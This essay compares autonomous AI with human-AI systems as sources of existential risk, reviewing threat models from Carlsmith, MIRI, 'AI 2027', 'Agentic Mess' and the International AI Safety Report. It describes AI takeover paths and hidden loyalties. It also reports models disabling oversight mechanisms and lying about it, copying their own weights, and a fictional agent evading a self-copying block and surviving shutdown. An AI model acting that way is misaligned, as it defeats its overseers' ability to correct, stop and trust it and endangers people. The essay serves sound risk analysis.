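# Autonomous AI and human-AI systems as sources of existential risk, and which is more likely

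## What counts as autonomous AI and what as a human-AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Researchers usually classify the possible scenarios by who or what does the damage. In some, an AI system acts on its own, against the wishes of everyone around it. In others, the damage comes from people and AI systems working together, such as in an army, a company, a government, or an economy so dependent on AI that nobody can control it. Researchers disagree about which kind is more likely, partly because they define the two categories differently.

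Two imagined cases show the difference. Suppose a company trains an AI to manage its computing systems, and during training the AI acquires an aim nobody gave it, such as acquiring as much computing power as it can. It copies itself to machines outside the company, pays people who do not know whom they are working for, and evades each attempt to switch it off. The engineers, the customers and the government all want it to stop. Now suppose a general plans to seize a state. In the past he would have needed thousands of officers, policemen and clerks to cooperate, and any of them might have refused. This general has AI systems that follow his orders to watch the population, identify opponents, fly drones and write propaganda.

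Either case could end in an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, include permanent dystopia as well as extinction. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also include the lasting disempowerment of humanity and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. The general's coup alone falls well short of this. Even to count as "catastrophic", a less severe category, Grey and Segerie require harm to reach about a tenth of the world's population. The coup would become existential only if the general's rule spread far beyond one country and became practically impossible to reverse, which is known as lock-in.

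The runaway AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The general's AI closely follows his intentions, which is what makes him dangerous. If he had taken it from a company that built it for another purpose, it would be aligned with its user but not its developer, so whether an AI is misaligned can depend on whose intentions it is judged against. Misalignment therefore cannot distinguish the two kinds of scenario, because a misaligned AI can also operate inside a firm under human direction.

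The difference is whether people direct the AI. An autonomous AI, such as a runaway AI, selects and pursues its course of action without people directing it, and people may be unable to stop it. A human-AI system, such as a general and his machines, consists of one or more people who consistently work with one or more AIs towards a goal.

### The "Paths to failure" definition and its grid

This definition of a human-AI system comes from *Paths to failure*, a short 2023 text by Daniel O'Connell, Ishan, Karl von Wendt, Péter Drótos and Sofia Bharadia. They met in that year's AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, and wanted to write concrete stories about how an AI might slip out of control. They first mapped the possible routes to that outcome, and they call the map preliminary and very likely incomplete.

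They note that most discussion of existential risk concerns AIs that act independently of people, and they think this is probably the dominant case. They also consider what they call a man-machine-system, in which one or more humans consistently interact with one or more AIs to pursue a specific goal. Their examples are a corporation that tries to maximise its shareholder value and a state that strives for global power.

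The definition sets no minimum size, so one person with a laptop qualifies. The word "consistently" excludes someone who asks an AI a single question. The goal must be specific but need not be malicious, so a company that breaks no law and intends no harm can fit the definition.

O'Connell and colleagues think the arrangement matters most while AIs are not yet fully agentic, meaning they cannot carry out a long task in the real world by themselves. People then supply the goals, the persistence, a model of how the world works, and strategic awareness. The AI supplies particular skills at a superhuman level, such as hacking, manipulating people or markets, or military strategy. Strategic awareness is the ability to model one's own place in the world and include oneself in one's plans. A planner who has it sees that an arrest (or, for an AI, a shutdown) would spoil the plan, and takes precautions.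 O'Connell and colleagues add that it does not imply consciousness. The general's case fits this division of labour, since he supplies the goal and an understanding of who threatens him, while the AI supplies the skill to break into the ministry's network.

AI now supplies part of the agency that people used to bring to human-AI systems. In 2023, O'Connell and colleagues had language models in mind, and pointed to AutoGPT, an early open-source attempt to make such a model act by itself, as a sign of what might follow. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) described AI agents as increasingly capable and reliable, though still prone to basic errors. A system still counts as a human-AI system if people and AIs work together towards a goal, whatever each contributes.

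Four assumptions lie behind the map:

- A sufficiently advanced AI will probably be uncontrollable, meaning that it can get round or counter every human attempt to correct its decisions or prevent its actions.
- It need not be generally intelligent, let alone superintelligent, to reach that point. Skill at hacking, at manipulation and at keeping people from coordinating could be enough.
- People will be able to build such an AI before they know how to give it a provably beneficial goal, so by default it will be misaligned.
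- Far more possible states of the world violate human values than preserve them, so a misaligned and uncontrollable AI would carry a significant probability of existential catastrophe.

A reader who rejects the third assumption can still use the definitions, but has less reason to expect the AI in a human-AI system to have its own goals.

O'Connell and colleagues then cross two variables: how much autonomy AIs have, and whether several powers compete or one dominates.

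| | Several competing powers | One dominant power |
|---|---|---|
| High AI autonomy | Many AIs take over more and more control, until society breaks down as a system | One misaligned AI dominates the future and probably destroys humanity |
| Low AI autonomy | The world as it stood in 2023 | One company or state uses AI to control the world and locks in its own values |

For the top left cell, O'Connell and colleagues borrow a scenario that the AI researcher Paul Christiano named "going out with a whimper". They link the breakdown to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The bottom right cell is a human-run singleton, a single decision-making power with no effective rival. They compare it to Orwell's *1984* and say that it need not end humanity. The general starts in the bottom left, as one ruler among many, and moves right only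 if he comes to dominate the world. They believe that every cell except the top right is unstable, and that people who rule through AI would end up as its figureheads, a process they call takeover from within.

The columns are divided by the number of distinct aims, not the number of machines. A thousand copies of a program that optimise for the same outcome count as one AI, while two programs that optimise for different outcomes count as two. The rows need more caution, because they treat autonomous AI and human-AI systems as separate kinds, although autonomy is a matter of degree. A company that hands one decision after another to its software moves from the lower row, human-AI systems, to the upper row, autonomous AI, with no obvious point at which it crosses over.

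Some disasters fall outside the grid, and O'Connell and colleagues give them a separate path, the AI-related accident. A docile AI might run a hacking attack that ends up destroying most networked infrastructure, inadvertently cause a nuclear war through misguided mass manipulation, or help someone develop a pandemic without anybody noticing what the help was for. The AI in these examples is neither uncontrollable nor misaligned in the sense of the four assumptions.

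### Vinge's amplified humans

Vernor Vinge had already distinguished between a machine that thinks for itself and a person whom machines make more capable in 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. They might build an intelligent computer, develop interfaces so intimate that computer users could reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent, or use biology to improve the natural intellect. Vinge gave "intelligence amplification" its own section, as another path to the singularity.

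O'Connell and colleagues do not list Vinge among the writers they drew on, and their unit of analysis differs from his. Vinge's amplified human is a single mind with greater abilities, while a company or state that works with AI consists of many people and machines, with a chain of command that can fail. The main question about such an organisation is who is in charge, which hardly comes up when one person's own faculties grow. Both texts suggest that superhuman ability may arrive in a system that still includes human beings.

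### What "autonomous" can mean

In technical use, "autonomous" usually means that an AI acts without step-by-step approval. Bengio and colleagues use "AI agents" in this sense, for systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. A programmer who sets an agent to rewrite some code overnight and reads the result in the morning has given up almost no control. Speed alone can produce this kind of autonomy. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one very large sell order and the high-frequency trading programs that reacted to it cut the value of American shares by almost a trillion dollars. Prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. The programs traded without a human approving each trade, though nobody thinks they had desires.

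"Autonomous" can also mean that the AI "chooses" its own goals, in the loose sense that training left it with a goal nobody with authority over the system intended. This kind of autonomy comes in degrees. An agent told to win a contract may decide by itself to study the rival bidders, which is only a choice of means. It may go on to collect money and access, because these help with almost any task. O'Connell and colleagues expect such instrumental goals, including power-seeking and self-improvement, once an AI has strategic awareness. At the far end, the AI has a final goal that nobody intended. Even then, it could cause a catastrophe without having anything we should call intentions. Chin's account of a sudden loss of control, also known as an AI takeover, requires only that the AI be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in disaster.

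In the remaining sense, an AI is autonomous when nobody can stop it. This is what O'Connell and colleagues mean by "uncontrollable", and Bengio and colleagues define loss of control in much the same way, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Whether an AI can be stopped depends on people as much as on the machine. It may be unstoppable because it outwits everyone who tries, or because hospitals, power grids and payments run on it and no government will accept the disruption of switching it off, which can happen even if the AI has no cunning or goals of its own.

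Autonomous AI, as a source of existential risk, pursues its own goals, acts without human direction, and may be impossible for people to stop. A system can have any one of these properties without the others. A firm's agents can work unsupervised for months and still stop when told to. A computer worm can defeat every effort to remove it while only following its instructions. An AI with a goal very different from human goals may run on a single machine, where an engineer can delete it. When a company advertises "autonomous agents", it means only that they work without step-by-step approval, and such agents are normally part of a human-AI system.

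### Commanded and uncommanded human-AI systems

Human-AI systems can be commanded or uncommanded. In a commanded system, an identifiable person or small group, such as a general, sets the goal and the AI carries it out. In an uncommanded system, such as a runaway economy, no person or AI chooses the course of the whole, and no one can easily change it. An uncommanded system may be as large as the world economy. It stretches the 2023 definition, which requires a specific goal, because the firms and states inside it each have one but the whole does not, even though it moves in a direction as if it did.

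Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, supply a good test for telling commanded systems from uncommanded ones, although they had different categories in mind. They ask what would happen if one agent behaved differently. If a loyal officer replaced the general, the danger would largely go away. But if one company in a race replaced its head, the successor would face the same investors and competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations, changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Vinge had used the same image in *The Coming Technological Singularity* to encourage his readers, arguing that people are free to nudge the initial conditions because small things start large avalanches. Zwetsloot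 and Dafoe use it to play down the effect of any one agent, which suits uncommanded systems better.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. On a prominent but still debated interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and so contributed to a war that many of them entered defensively. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. They describe a similar danger from AI in nuclear deterrence. Better data analysis might let a state track an enemy's missiles and submarines. Even a defensively minded government would then feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, which could start a war fought without any AI.

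In real cases, what happens often depends on both the people in command and the pressures on them. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. In one sense somebody was in command, since identifiable people made that decision. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that more or better engineers would not have been enough while the incentives stayed the same. Most companies that build or use AI fall somewhere between commanded and uncommanded systems, so the distinction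 works best as a question about how much a system would change if the people at the top changed.

### How other threat models divide the same ground

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered the structural perspective as a supplement to an older division of AI risk into misuse and accidents. Misuse is unethical use by people, most clearly malicious use, and accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Both categories describe the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed, while the structural perspective also includes the earlier steps.

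The general's coup is plainly misuse. The runaway AI has to count as an accident, a word some writers dislike. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* reads the post as saying that much existential risk, perhaps even most, comes from unintended events caused by negligence, which would put it between the two labels. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The boundaries of the structural category are also blurred. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges in one footnote that they will be vague if the term means risks in which structural causes are especially important, and notes in another that the category overlaps with misuse and accident. The overlap is hard to avoid because competition can push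 people towards both carelessness and malice.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, which is intentional; an AI race, which is environmental or structural; organisational risks, which are accidental; and rogue AIs, which are a danger internal to the technology. Their "rogue AIs" come close to autonomous AI. Malicious use includes most commanded human-AI systems, such as rulers who use censorship and mass surveillance to concentrate power irreversibly. The AI race corresponds roughly to uncommanded systems, since it drives everyone to deploy unsafe AI although this is in nobody's interest. The two classifications differ when somebody deliberately releases an AI agent that no one controls. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as malicious use, even if the AI is fully autonomous, because they classify risks by how they began.

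Grey and Segerie also sort risks by cause, according to whether primary responsibility lies with people (misuse), AI systems (misalignment) or the interaction of many parts (systemic risk). They place concentration of power and the lock-in of values under systemic risk. The general could therefore go under misuse, because he intends harm, or under systemic risk, because he concentrates power. They acknowledge that most real risks will combine several causes, but keep the categories to help explain them.

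Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They list loss of control as a malfunction, alongside fabricated facts and faulty code. This suits an AI that escapes the control of careful owners, but it makes a takeover look like an extreme product defect. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and the two examples are effects on jobs and on people's capacity to make their own choices. The seizure of a state has no heading of its own and fits best under malicious use, although the headings there concern criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

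Another approach is to record which entity causes a risk. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing documents and coded 1,480 of them by cause. It attributes 42% to a decision or action by an AI system, 38% to a human one (37% elsewhere in the article) and 21% to "other". These are shares of entries in documents, so an entry about leaked personal data counts as much as one about extinction, and a danger that ten documents mention can be counted ten times. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture likelihood or severity. The shares also changed as the sample grew. For the first edition, in 2024, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported 51% for AI and 34% for humans. The collection has since grown from 43 documents to more than 70, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). These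 figures do not show that AI is more likely than people to cause a catastrophe.

The 21% classified as "other" is the most interesting figure for human-AI systems and the hardest to interpret. In the article, "other" includes risks that arise from the interaction of humans and AI, but also every entry whose cause is ambiguous or missing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the category as "some other reason or ambiguous" and doesn't mention interaction. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks emerge from interaction, but found that the documents they surveyed rarely developed the idea. A commanded system like the general's would mostly go under "human" anyway, because a human decision starts it.

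In Chin's scheme, the entity behind a risk can be humans, AI, or a combination of the two, with a wide spectrum in between where AIs operate at different levels of autonomy. However, Chin doesn't assign any of the six catastrophic risks considered to the combination. Chin attributes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to humans and sudden loss of control to AI, and labels the other four (cyber offence, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk) "variable". Chin's historical parallel for sudden loss of control is the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, in which the military overthrew President Salvador Allende. An AI takeover and a human seizure of power look alike to the government being overthrown, even though the scheme assigns them to different entities.

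Chin also mentions an earlier classification that sorts global catastrophic risks from AI by agency into five categories: human agency, AI agency, the relationship between the two, many agents, and no agency. This is the closest of the schemes compared here to the division into autonomous AI, commanded systems and uncommanded systems.

### Four cases on the border

These differences matter mainly in cases that mix human and machine agency. Versions of four such cases recur in the literature.

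An AI has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately given it a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, while its official owners believe it works for them. A figurehead ruler signs decrees and appears in public, but an AI makes the decisions. A company run mostly by AI agents still has owners and a few managers, but hardly anyone reads the agents' decisions. In other cases, a person orders an attack and leaves an AI to carry it out, and the AI picks the targets and adapts as it goes.

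None of the writers classified these four cases. The table entries are based on their published definitions, with two answers where the wording supports both.

| Scheme | AI with a secret loyalty | Figurehead for an AI | Company run mostly by agents | Attack a person starts and an AI executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI or human-AI system | Commanded human-AI system | Autonomous AI | Uncommanded human-AI system, if nobody sets its course | Commanded human-AI system, while the person's goal governs it |
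| O'Connell and colleagues | Man-machine-system | Takeover from within, complete | Man-machine-system with rising AI autonomy | Man-machine-system if the person stays involved; otherwise autonomous AI or accident |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident or structural | Structural | Misuse |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Rogue AI or AI race | AI race | Malicious use |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse | Misalignment or systemic | Systemic | Misuse |
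| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction (loss of control) | Systemic, once such companies are common | Malicious use |
| Slattery and colleagues (entity) | Human or AI | AI or other | Other | Human or AI |
| Chin (entity) | Humans or combination | AI | Variable | Variable |

To its official owners, an AI with a secret loyalty would look like the runaway AI, because it pursues an aim they never gave it and deceives them about it. They could recognize it as misuse, and therefore as a human-AI system, only if they knew about the hidden beneficiary. If the beneficiary dies and the AI continues to act on the loyalty, it becomes an autonomous AI because nobody directs it any longer, even though its programming hasn't changed. Slattery and colleagues allow exactly one entity for each risk, so a coder using their scheme would have to choose between the person who planted the loyalty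 and the AI that acted on it.

The figurehead poses the opposite difficulty. His subjects and foreign governments see a dictatorship and would blame a man's abuse of power, but the table lists the case under autonomous AI because the AI decides the country's course. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories fit the case badly. It could be an accident, since the ruler did not intend to hand over his power, or a structural outcome, if rivalry with other states left him little choice but to rely on the AI. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, it could similarly be classed as a rogue AI or as the result of a race that compelled him to cede control.

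How to classify a company staffed mostly by AI agents depends on facts that outsiders can rarely check. If its board still decides what the firm is for and can make the agents change direction, it is a commanded system with very few people in it. If the board only approves what the agents propose, because every competitor does the same and a slower firm would fail, nobody is in command. Bengio and colleagues' systemic category requires widespread deployment, so a single company of this kind would not qualify until it had many imitators.

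The definitions differ most on the attack, which can count as either kind. Hendrycks and colleagues, who look at how the trouble began, would call it malicious use even if the attacker deliberately released the AI and had no way to recall it. O'Connell and colleagues require people who consistently interact with the AI, which excludes an attacker who gives one order and leaves. Under the test of direction, the attack remains a commanded system as long as the AI carries out the person's goal, however freely it chooses the means. It becomes autonomous AI when the AI begins to pursue something that the attacker did not ask for and cannot call off. To classify the attack, an investigator would have to establish which was happening when the damage became irreversible.

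## The case that autonomous AI is the main danger

People who regard autonomous AI as the main danger usually argue in four steps, none of which requires anyone to use AI for a bad purpose. Developers will build AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful. Some of those goals will be wrong. Power helps with almost any goal, so an AI with a wrong goal has a reason to seek power over people. If it is capable enough, it will win the resulting conflict, and people will have no way to recover.

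Writers who accept this outline still disagree about how likely each step is. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from about 5% to more than 90%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability. He was then at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on existential risk, among other causes. His premises concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at at least some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what the system would gain from power over people.

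The estimate covers autonomous AI and leaves out human-AI systems. Carlsmith counts nations and companies as human agents, though he says this does not necessarily make them harmless. He considers only power-seeking that an AI's designers did not intend. The estimate does not cover a general who orders his AI to seize a state.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
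|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
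| Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the result, about 5%, in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Carlsmith gave his lowest figures to the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expects it to be very difficult to build an AI that would not seek power improperly in any physically possible situation. But a developer who limits what an AI can do, watches it and controls where it works may need only an AI that does not seek power improperly in the situations it actually meets, and training that punishes visible power-seeking might do much to produce one. An AI could also pretend to be safer than it is. Carlsmith considers this a possible but fairly specific scenario, since the AI has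 to care about being deployed and the developers have to miss the deception.

The fifth premise goes from a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, to the end of human control, which is far worse. Before that point, governments could recall products, pass laws or ban some systems. Carlsmith points out that people have held back from technologies before, including human cloning and, after accidents, nuclear power. He fears that this time competition would put anyone who was careful at a disadvantage.

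Carlsmith's numbers also include doubts about timing. A reader who now treats the first two premises as certain gets about 10% from his 2021 figures for the remaining four. Carlsmith warns against relying too heavily on these estimates. Long chains of premises can push an estimate down because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. He also notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, which could push his estimate up.

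### How a wrong goal leads to power-seeking

Most misaligned behaviour does not threaten humanity's future. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to one town and neglects another. People in the neglected town may suffer badly, but the AI is not trying to stop engineers from fixing it. The AI would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations or resisted when people tried to take the grid away from it.

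Instrumental convergence is the claim that connects the two kinds of behaviour. It holds that an AI with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable, and acquires technology and resources. In Carlsmith's version, if a strategically aware AI makes plans towards a problematic goal, we should by default expect it to also seek power improperly in some circumstances.

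OpenAI found a simple version of this in a simulated game of hide-and-seek between two teams of AIs. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. It gave neither team a reward for touching the blocks and ramps, yet both learned to take control of them. The hiders even locked up ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could have used them to climb over the defences. Carlsmith concedes that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much the AIs were planning.

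Instrumental convergence describes a tendency, and Carlsmith accepts that there could be exceptions. Training might produce an AI that pursues a flawed goal but never considers plans that involve seizing power, even though it understands that power would help. He thinks this would be delicate to arrange. The claim also concerns only what an AI would do in some possible situation. A catastrophe requires that the AI actually gets into such a situation and that nobody stops it there.

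### MIRI's stronger version

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has studied the technical side of this problem for two decades and considers every step nearly certain. *The Problem*, a MIRI essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger, reports that the institute's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments adopt an aggressive policy soon. The essay is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including science and war.

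MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Stockfish, a chess program, adapts to every obstacle and keeps playing to win, without any ill will toward its opponent. An AI that could run a large engineering project would need similar persistence. If its goal were wrong, an engineer who tried to correct the goal or switch the AI off would be another obstacle.

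An AI could end up with the wrong goal because engineers do not write its goals into it. They set up a training process that adjusts the AI until its behaviour scores well, and they cannot inspect the result to see what it will pursue. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured people who had more surviving children but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food that they indulge even when it harms them. Testing might not reveal the problem. MIRI says you cannot find out whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

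To explain how an AI could win, MIRI asks readers to imagine, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments and construction would slow them down, but expects such an AI to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which it could test and multiply quickly. It says people would then be in the AI's way because they use land, water and energy, could build a rival superintelligence, and need a planet that the AI's factories have not overheated. Some economists' reasoning suggests that even a much stronger party gains by trading with a weaker one, but MIRI replies that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

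Carlsmith and MIRI differ most over whether people can learn from failures. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots, smaller failures that alert developers and governments before a very large one. MIRI expects an AI to behave well until it can win, so people would learn little from the failures they see about how to prevent a takeover, and they would have to prevent it on the first attempt. Carlsmith grants that some AIs might wait this way long after their release. Nobody has yet observed an AI with a real opportunity to take over, so the evidence cannot settle the disagreement.

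If the four steps were independent, each would need a probability of about 97% to support an estimate of more than 90%. MIRI would deny that they are independent, because it thinks the persistence that makes an AI useful also makes it resist correction. Even if that is right, it does not follow that training will almost always miss its target. For that claim, the essay relies heavily on the comparison with evolution. But as Carlsmith notes, the two processes differ in an important way, because people can steer many parts of the one that produces an AI.

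### Why a human ruler might be less dangerous

MIRI argues that a dictator with artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not control it. In its phrase, "the ASI has you". It expects extinction whether a company or an army builds the system, and whether the state behind it is a democracy or a dictatorship. If so, human misuse of the most powerful systems is hardly a separate danger, because nobody would remain in control of them. This argument depends on whether people could keep control of such systems, which is a large question of its own.

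The comparison holds even if the dictator keeps control. He needs living people to rule, to grow his food and to carry out at least some of his orders. He also breathes the same air and drinks the same water, so he has reasons to preserve the conditions for human life. Carlsmith observes that companies and other human organisations remain limited by human abilities and, in important ways, guided by human values. An organisation made up entirely of AIs would have no such limits unless someone had managed to build them in.

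Other people can also bargain with a human ruler by offering him money, safety or a comfortable exile, or by threatening retaliation. Carlsmith notes that an AI may have no "return address" for an enemy to strike, that biological weapons would not hurt it, and that it might keep copies of itself in many places. A human ruler also eventually dies, which has often given his country another chance.

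These arguments concern how bad the outcome would be, and they are strongest for extinction. An existential catastrophe could also be a regime that lasts indefinitely. A ruler with capable AI might need fewer people than any ruler before him and leave behind a system that survived his death. The arguments also don't cover how likely each kind of danger is, and a less severe danger could still be the greater one if it were much more likely.

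### The race ending of "AI 2027"

The best-known recent story of such a takeover is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and several others published in 2025. They wrote two endings, "slowdown" and "race", and said they aimed for predictive accuracy, although they present the story as only one of many possible futures.

By mid-2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has AI agents that do most of its research and development, which makes its progress ten times as fast. The agents help create Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher that is misaligned. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain discovers this and shuts Agent-4 down. In the race ending, the United States does not stop because it is too determined to stay ahead of China.

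The superhuman AI that follows must get people to use it everywhere. AI 2027 treats this as fairly easy because people already wanted to. The AI plans the rollout and persuades the public, and its remaining opponents lose credibility. It gains so much influence over the government that officials are very unlikely to shut it down. The country then builds robots quickly, supposedly for its own benefit. Meanwhile, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate what people take to be a peace agreement, which produces a joint system called Consensus-1.

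For about three months, Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels but leaves inhabited areas alone. Then people get in its way. In a passage quoted in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones hunt down the survivors. The robots keep building, and eventually the AI sends probes into space.

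Humans stop directing events years before the attack, some time between the creation of Agent-4 and the construction of the robots. Until then, OpenBrain is a human-AI system whose managers could change its course. Afterwards, officials still sign the orders, but the AI has arranged for them to be the orders it needs. Nobody would notice the change, and from outside the country would look like a state using AI very successfully against a rival.

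*My response to AI 2027* objects that the story gives extraordinary abilities to only one side. If the defenders also had powerful AI, a biological attack would be much less certain to succeed. This is a good objection if some of the powerful AIs side with people, but in the race ending none do, because the rivals' systems have joined forces. AI Futures Project later reconsidered how many competitors there would be. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were close together at the start of that year, and presents a scenario in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind it. More competitors make a quiet takeover by a single AI harder, but they also give each company a reason to hurry.

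### "Agentic Mess": a takeover without a mastermind

A takeover could also begin with an AI that is not especially clever and has no plan to rule anyone. *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), written at the same AI Safety Camp that produced *Paths to failure*, imagines such a case. The story begins when volunteers publish thousands of specialised AI agents on the internet, where the agents learn to trade services with one another.

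A small group of developers releases an agent that can rewrite its own instructions, and asks it to maximize its average score on a set of tests, such as chess problems and mathematics. They include a routine that prevents it from running copies of itself. The agent treats the resulting error messages as a bug and gets around them with the help of another AI. When one of the developers switches off the server, test results keep coming in because copies are already running elsewhere. Humans have lost control of the agent within days because of a change it intended as a repair.

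People write programs to detect and delete the copies, and the copies that hide best survive, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Some copies break into servers, and others bribe or threaten people. They fight each other for computing power, and the damage brings down payments, supply chains and electricity. The blackouts harm the agents too, so one of the strongest offers to restore order in return for human help, and desperate people accept. Life becomes nearly normal again, but that agent now controls most technical infrastructure and sabotages anyone who tries to build their own.

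In the story by von Wendt and colleagues, nobody designs this outcome, and no AI plans it until late on. It requires only an agent that benefits from copying itself and a process that removes the copies that are easiest to catch. But Kokotajlo, commenting on the story, thought that the best AI would always be in the large companies, and that open-source models were not yet capable enough to sustain this kind of self-improvement. Von Wendt agreed. He said his group had chosen the scenario because few people had described it in detail, and that they did not think it the most likely.

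### What its holders claimed in 2026

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned in protest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reported that Coxon's own estimate was 10% over the same period.

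These numbers cover extinction caused by AI in any way, including through a plague that terrorists designed with an AI's help. Neither newspaper reported how much of the 10% comes from autonomous AI. Hubinger probably had loss of control mainly in mind, because the debate was largely about it and his job is to prevent it. His figure is the considered guess of someone who works on these systems every day, but the newspaper reported no calculation behind it.

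Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a narrower claim in the same month. He warned that AI agents acting as a swarm might gain control of the internet within a year, perhaps within six months, if companies did not put more time into safeguards, The Korea Times reported. Losing the internet would be a disaster, and the disaster in "Agentic Mess" begins that way, but people could conceivably recover. Amodei has not clearly ranked autonomous AI above misuse. In January, the dangers he named included an AI seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals making biological weapons, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In June, he wrote that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" the biological ones.

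In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues did not think existing AI systems could cause such a loss of control. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they set three conditions for it. AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use their capabilities that way, and people must deploy them where they have the access to do harm. Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the capabilities, but not at the necessary level.

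The examples Bengio and colleagues gave show how far AI systems were from being able to take over at the time. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers in the real world, and agents lost track of long tasks. A takeover would require an AI to combine many such abilities over a long period while people were trying to stop it. Bengio and colleagues also reported that some experts think AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will detect the problem in time.

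Their assessment came before the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested broke into other organisations' computer systems. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still judged current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control. It added that some early signs suggested highly autonomous systems that pursue goals were "an imminent concern". The two judgements are compatible because the second is about how soon those capabilities may change.

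### Could an AI defeat an army?

Many AI takeover stories move from computers to armies in a sentence or two. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (October 2026), Steckler argues that this step is their weakest point. He quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who describes a swarm of rogue agents that gains control of an AI company and the next AI systems it develops. If governments and armies had come to depend on those systems, the swarm could then seize military power. Steckler takes the escapes and break-ins of 2026 seriously, but he doubts that they are the beginning of such a takeover.

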